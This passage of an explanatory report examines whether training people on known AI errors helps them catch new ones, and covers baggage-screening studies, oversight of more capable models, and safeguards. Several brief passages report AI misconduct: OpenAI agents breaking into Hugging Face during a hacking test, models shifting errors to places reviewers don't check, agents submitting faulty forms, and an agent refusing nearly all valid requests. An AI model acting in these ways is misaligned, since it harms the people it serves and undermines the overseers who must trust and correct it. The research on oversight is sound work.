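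The study also did not randomly assign people to use LLMs, so frequent users may already have been more attentive readers. A vote among five frequent users is more reliable than one person's judgement, and hospitals seldom have five people to check an AI's answer. The models are now old, and an AI's writing style may change less between versions than its pattern of medical mistakes. The study shows that experience with one version of an AI can remain useful with the next, but for a different skill from catching AI failures.

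### Rare errors and planted test cases

Even a well-trained person may miss an error because errors are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe had people search mock X-rays of baggage. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when only one bag in 100 did. They also spent less time searching when targets were less frequent.

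In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that making targets rare mostly changes people's criterion, not their sensitivity. People need stronger evidence before they report a weapon, which is the opposite of blanket distrust. Most of the experiments on AI errors therefore probably overestimate how often people catch errors at work, because errors were far more common in them than in a good clinical system.

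The prevalence effect could also hide transfer. A chest X-ray reader might have learnt to recognise a novel failure and still accept it after the software has produced 300 correct outputs in a row. Training before the software goes into use can't prevent this by itself, because the run of correct outputs begins after the training ends.

Because real threats are rare, airport X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message telling screeners that the threat was artificial if they stopped the bag, or what they missed if they let it pass. Screeners therefore see more threats than passengers actually carry, and they get feedback that real bags seldom provide. Wolfe and colleagues found some support for this idea in the laboratory, where short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped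 people keep a better threshold for deciding that a target was present when targets later became rare and feedback stopped.

A hospital could do something similar with its AI. Suppose the invented chest X-ray software makes five errors in 1,000 outputs. Adding 20 old X-rays that the AI got wrong would raise the rate of errors the reader sees from one in 200 outputs to about one in 41. Using old X-rays with known diagnoses is safer than altering the software's marks on a current patient's image, because a planted error left in by mistake could harm the patient. The reader would spend time on 20 extra images, though, and might start to treat every strange output as a test.

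Planted cases have the same limit as the course: they can include only errors that somebody has already found. Screeners who see the same library of weapons for years may memorize it. But a hospital that keeps adding newly discovered types of error could also use them to measure transfer. Each reader's first case of a new type would test whether they catch an unfamiliar error, at a fairly realistic error rate, and 40 readers would give 40 such observations.

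### What a transferable course would contain

Together, these studies suggest how to design failure-case training that is more likely to help people catch new kinds of failure. No study has tested the whole design, or shown that any part of it makes people better at catching new types of AI error. The table separates the evidence from the inference.

| Part of the course | Closest evidence | What is inference |
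|---|---|---|
| Many types of error from every function of the software, with varied examples of each | Varied practice helped the Delft pilots in a new situation, and McCarley and colleagues found that practice on four similar knives transferred only partly | Variety among AI errors helps with types outside the course |
| Wrong and correct outputs in mixed order, with no announcement of what comes next | Casner's pilots did badly when rehearsed emergencies came in unfamiliar ways | Unannounced errors in a course prepare people for errors at work |
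| Trainees decide what is wrong and why before they get the answer | Keith and Frese found large benefits on unfamiliar tasks, mostly with software | Diagnosing an AI's errors has the same benefit as correcting one's own |
| Trainees compare unlike errors and look for a common cause | Comparing stories helped students solve the tumour problem | AI errors have common causes that users can understand and apply |
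| Trainees practise checking outputs against independent evidence | Students who had met a wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation checked later ones thoroughly | The habit extends to other functions, for which the spacecraft experiments found no clear sign |
| Planted errors continue after the course, with new types added | Practice with frequent targets helped people find rare ones in Wolfe's experiments | The same works for AI output and for types nobody has planted yet |

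The chest X-ray readers would work through a mixed set of images instead of a dozen nipple shadows followed by a dozen shoulder blades. The software would have read most of the images correctly, but the set would also include false nodules, false fluid and unmarked tumours. The readers would commit to an answer before seeing the diagnosis, then explain what had misled the software whenever it was wrong. Occasionally they would compare two errors, such as a nipple shadow and an underexposed image, and discuss which other images might mislead the software for the same reason.

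Some parts of the design conflict. Mixing in many correct outputs keeps trainees from concluding that the software is usually wrong, as participants in the debugging exercise by He and colleagues may have done, but it leaves time to show fewer errors. Including more types of error also means fewer examples of each, and a reader who has seen only one nipple shadow may not recognise the next. The studies don't show which balance is best, and it probably depends on how much the errors have in common.

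A broader course might also appear to produce transfer when it only covers more types of error. If readers study 12 types instead of two, the course will have covered more of the errors they meet at work, so their overall catch rate could rise even with a transfer ratio of zero. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group 12 examples of each of two types and another group two examples of each of 12 types, then test both groups on a type that neither course included. If the second group showed higher sensitivity (*d′*) to that type, the variety itself would have helped.

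## Overseeing more capable AI systems

Failure-case training works only if trainers can find an AI's errors and trainees can recognise them afterwards. Both may become harder as AI systems improve. Developers may fix the errors that a course teaches. The remaining errors may be rare, or too convincing or difficult for a reviewer to judge, and models may learn to make them where nobody checks. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

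### Known errors and remaining errors

When developers fix known errors, a course built on those errors covers less of what users still have to catch, as happened between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The strongest counterargument is that total errors may also fall, and patients are no worse off if a course prevents few errors because the software makes few.

But the total number of errors also depends on how much people use the system. If the error rate falls to a fifth and people use the software ten times as much, the number of errors doubles. Better models encourage this kind of growth. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of addition. Early language models failed at simple sums so often that nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, so people had reason to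 start relying on them and might not expect a failure at a sum as simple as 3,913 plus 92.

Known errors don't always disappear either. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers removed faulty questions from standard tests of simple tasks and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test. In most of the original tests, however, wrong answer keys or bad questions caused most of the apparent errors. Trainers who collect failure cases from such tests without checking them could teach people to reject correct answers.

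An update can also make a model worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers retrained several models to sound warmer, and the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. These models are old now, but trainers should probably retest old failure cases on each new version before dropping them from a course.

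### Rare errors

As the prevalence effect in baggage screening suggests, people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Rarity also makes checking expensive:

time per error caught = time per check ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

Suppose a two-minute check reveals half of the errors in a system's outputs. If one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer needs 40 minutes on average to catch an error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, catching an error takes about 67 hours. A reviewer who checks less as the software improves may therefore be sensible rather than complacent, unless a missed error would do great harm.

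Trainees also get less practice when AI errors are rarer. A chest X-ray reader who sees 50 AI outputs a day, one in 1,000 of them wrong, sees an error every 20 working days on average. If a tenth of those errors are of a kind the course covered, the reader sees one of them about once a year and may have forgotten the lesson by then.

Even trainers can miss failures that appear only occasionally. *Beyond accuracy* describes a study that tested 12 LLMs as tools for automating medical assessments, running each model three times. Several models that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 scored 96.0% on instructions about word count, but 88.0% on a stricter measure of reliability. A trainer who tests each case once may think an old error is gone when it has only become less frequent.

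When errors are rare, people may miss fewer in total even if they catch a smaller share of them, as in the earlier example of the updated chest X-ray software. The system becomes more dangerous overall only if people miss more errors, for example because they use it much more, or if the remaining errors are much more serious. Planted errors can also keep reviewers in practice, and software that picks out suspicious outputs could raise the error rate among the outputs that people review.

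### Convincing errors and difficult checks

The third claim has the most direct evidence, although much of it is dated. Zhou and colleagues compared 32 language models, the latest of which were 2023 versions of GPT-4. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions on geography and science, and editing or reorganising text. The researchers classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not really answering the question).

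Newer models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they had largely stopped avoiding questions. Users can hardly mistake an avoidant response for a correct one, but they could miss a wrong answer. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets ten wrong, while its successor answers 70 correctly, avoids two and gets 28 wrong. Accuracy has risen by 30 points, yet users have almost three times as many wrong answers to catch.

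In a second part of the study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. The only questions on which they seldom did so were easy sums and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Answers to both are easy to check. Nobody was trained on known AI failures, so the study can't show whether such training would have helped. Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

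Evidence on experts and current models is weaker. The trial of accuracy cues with ChatGPT-5.1 involved physicians, but the researchers had planted the errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than the model's own. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that five recent models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and that their few errors were concentrated in questions involving Bayesian probability or changing scientific knowledge. This pattern weakens the idea that the remaining errors must be scattered, and a course could teach people where to expect them. But a clinician who knows that the model is bad at probability still has to do the calculation to check a particular answer.

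One reply to the third claim is that reviewers can also get help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. People who consulted a language model could make good decisions on questions that neither they nor the model could easily answer alone. On the exam questions, though, their confidence matched their accuracy less well than when people or the model worked alone.

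Reviewers may also do better if the process makes them stop and check. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) added human checkpoints to AI-assisted social science, so that a person could stop a weak design before it led to a finished paper. Critical failures fell sharply, and the improvement was largest with a little-known historical data set, where the model had the least relevant material to draw on. This is encouraging for catching new kinds of failure, because the checkpoints didn't depend on a list of known errors. However, many of the studies still did not credibly support their causal conclusions.

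### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics provides a recent example of work that even experts struggle to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If each group has one main result, about 216 main results have no formal proof in Lean.

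In a Lean proof, the author writes every definition and step in code, and a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The word "sorry" marks a gap the author has not yet filled. According to Quartz (2026), an earlier OpenAI release of ten results had no such gaps, so the computer had checked every step. The method works the same way for a wrong sign, a forgotten case or a kind of mistake no mathematician has seen.

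OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding it.

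Every mathematician knows about sign errors, so this was not a new type of failure. But finding the wrong sign in a long proof requires following the argument, which can be difficult even for a specialist. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and, according to the same article, found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a Lean check. These individual reports don't show how often people catch errors, or that the model is usually wrong. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

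People also need to check formal proofs, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the code matches the claims in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied the model's earlier solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The team found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs.

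Failure-case training could still be useful. Reviewers could study examples where the code and the paper disagree, and let the computer check the logical steps. They would have less to learn than if they had to find any error in a proof, and the types of failure might change less from one model to the next, because they come from the translation into code. Nobody has tested such a course, and most work has no equivalent of Lean. For example, no program can prove that a shadow on a chest X-ray is harmless.

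### Approval and conduct

The fourth claim is that models trained on human approval may shift their errors to places reviewers don't check, although developers can weaken the incentive to do so by rewarding answers that turn out to be correct over answers that people like.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, can also fail by behaving unacceptably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Training people to spot wrong answers would not prepare them for this kind of failure, because an agent can reach a correct answer by unacceptable means. Reviewers would need to check what the agent did as well as what it produced.

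Users who know where a model fails as a chatbot may also be wrong to expect it to fail in the same places as an agent. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) describe an earlier study by their laboratory in which leading models looked for errors in invented patient records. The models flagged 91% of the errors when asked directly. When they had to fill in an insurance form in a web browser, they flagged fewer than 0.5% and submitted the faulty forms.

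### Checkers trained on known errors

People seem to transfer little from known errors to new ones, but software might do better. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained one image-recognition model to predict when another would misidentify an image. They trained their main checker only on images that one attack program had altered slightly to mislead the other model. They then tested it on that attack and eight other sources of error, such as ordinary photographs, blurred ones and images altered by different attacks.

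The score averages the checker's accuracy on images the model got right and its accuracy on images the model got wrong, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares the checker with a simple rule that counts the model's answer as correct whenever the model's confidence is above 70%.

| Images in the test | Trained checker | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the attack used in training | 75.4% | 53.6% |
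| Altered by a different attack (PGD) | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Blurred photographs | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| Average over all nine sources | 70.4% | 65.1% |

The checker therefore transferred well. Taking guessing as the untrained baseline, it gained about 25 points on the source it was trained on and an average of 20 on the other eight, a transfer ratio of roughly 0.8. It also scored between 62% and 71% on five further sets of images, which included sketches and objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. Checkers trained on one image model could predict the errors of a model with a different design almost as well, so a checker may still work after a model is updated.

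The choice of training errors greatly affected the results. On a simpler set of images, a checker trained on the least altered images averaged 74.3%, but one trained on the most altered ones scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Han and Zhang suggest that slightly altered images are more informative because they lie close to the line between what the model gets right and what it gets wrong. It is not yet known whether people also learn more from such borderline cases.

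Good average scores can hide a serious weakness. In a test on tissue images from patients with bowel cancer, a checker averaged 81.8% over nine sources but only 56.9% when the colours were more or less intense than usual. A hospital might see this change with a new slide scanner.

The scores also look less impressive when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a checker correctly classifies 70% of the wrong outputs and 70% of the correct ones. It would flag 70 errors along with 2,970 correct outputs. Reviewing only the flagged outputs would save some work, but errors would still be rare among them, at about one in 43 instead of one in 100, and reviewers would miss the other 30 errors.

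Arora and Liu tested whether one AI agent could train another to handle unfamiliar errors. The trainee had to complete insurance requests for genome sequencing, or stop and name the problem if a patient's record was faulty. The trainer, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, had 20 practice cases. It could change the trainee's instructions, its underlying model, and the software that connected the model to the browser. The test used 180 other cases, 141 of which had one of 23 kinds of fault.

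The researchers divided the faulty cases much as a study of human transfer should. In 79 cases the type of fault had appeared during practice, in 29 a closely related type had appeared, and in 33 neither had. For example, two patients sharing a name was closely related to two patients sharing both a name and a date of birth. The researchers could draw no clear conclusion about transfer, because success rates varied widely between the three groups for untrained agents too, so some types were probably harder to spot.

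The test was also too small and too noisy to give a clear result. With about 30 cases in a group, a catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Three training runs on identical practice cases produced agents that scored 0.199, 0.323 and 0.501 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment involved no human trainees, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about how training affects people.

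An untrained agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash refused to submit 38 of the 39 valid requests, whereas the agents in the earlier study submitted nearly everything. The researchers suspect that companies had changed their models without announcing it, although the new test also contained more types of fault. If they are right, people trained to expect these agents to submit faulty forms would have been watching for the wrong failure.

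### Safeguards that don't depend on the failure type

If people can't learn every failure in advance, some protection has to come from measures that don't depend on knowing the failure. The table compares three of these measures.

| Safeguard | Why it can work for novel failures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | It compares the output with other evidence, whatever caused the error | The other evidence has the same weakness, or none exists |
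| Monitoring of outcomes | Harm can show up in the results even if nobody noticed the error | Results arrive too late, or nobody links them to the AI |
| Limits on use | The AI can't act where a failure would be too costly | The AI errs within its permitted uses |

A check can catch an AI model's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. A second AI model may not meet this condition. In the medical genetics study, models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25%. If the second model also made half of the first model's errors, both would be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many. A laboratory test or an earlier X-ray may be a better check than another model.

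Monitoring can reveal a problem that no single case makes obvious, as with the sepsis alerts, but it takes longer when errors are rarer. By a rough calculation, to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that its AI's error rate has doubled, a hospital needs to check about 80 outputs if the original rate was 10%, and about 9,000 if it was 0.1%. If the errors cause severe harm, the hospital may not be able to wait for that many patients.

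Limits on how AI is used, like conditional delegation in comment moderation, can prevent harm even when nobody detects an error. For example, a hospital could let its chest X-ray software decide which images radiologists read first, but not let it clear any patient without a radiologist's opinion. The software could still delay an urgent case by placing it too low in the queue. Newer models decline to answer less often than older ones did, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could also teach models used in medicine to refuse questions they are likely to get wrong.

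Such limits can also hinder an agent's legitimate work. Arora and Liu gave their trainer agent no internet access and kept the test cases on a separate virtual machine so that it could not look up the answers. They found no sign that it tried to get around these barriers. But a perfect form required exact diagnostic codes from a large standard list, and without the internet the agent could not give its trainee that list. The researchers now propose read-only access to a short list of approved websites, with a record of everything the agent looks up.
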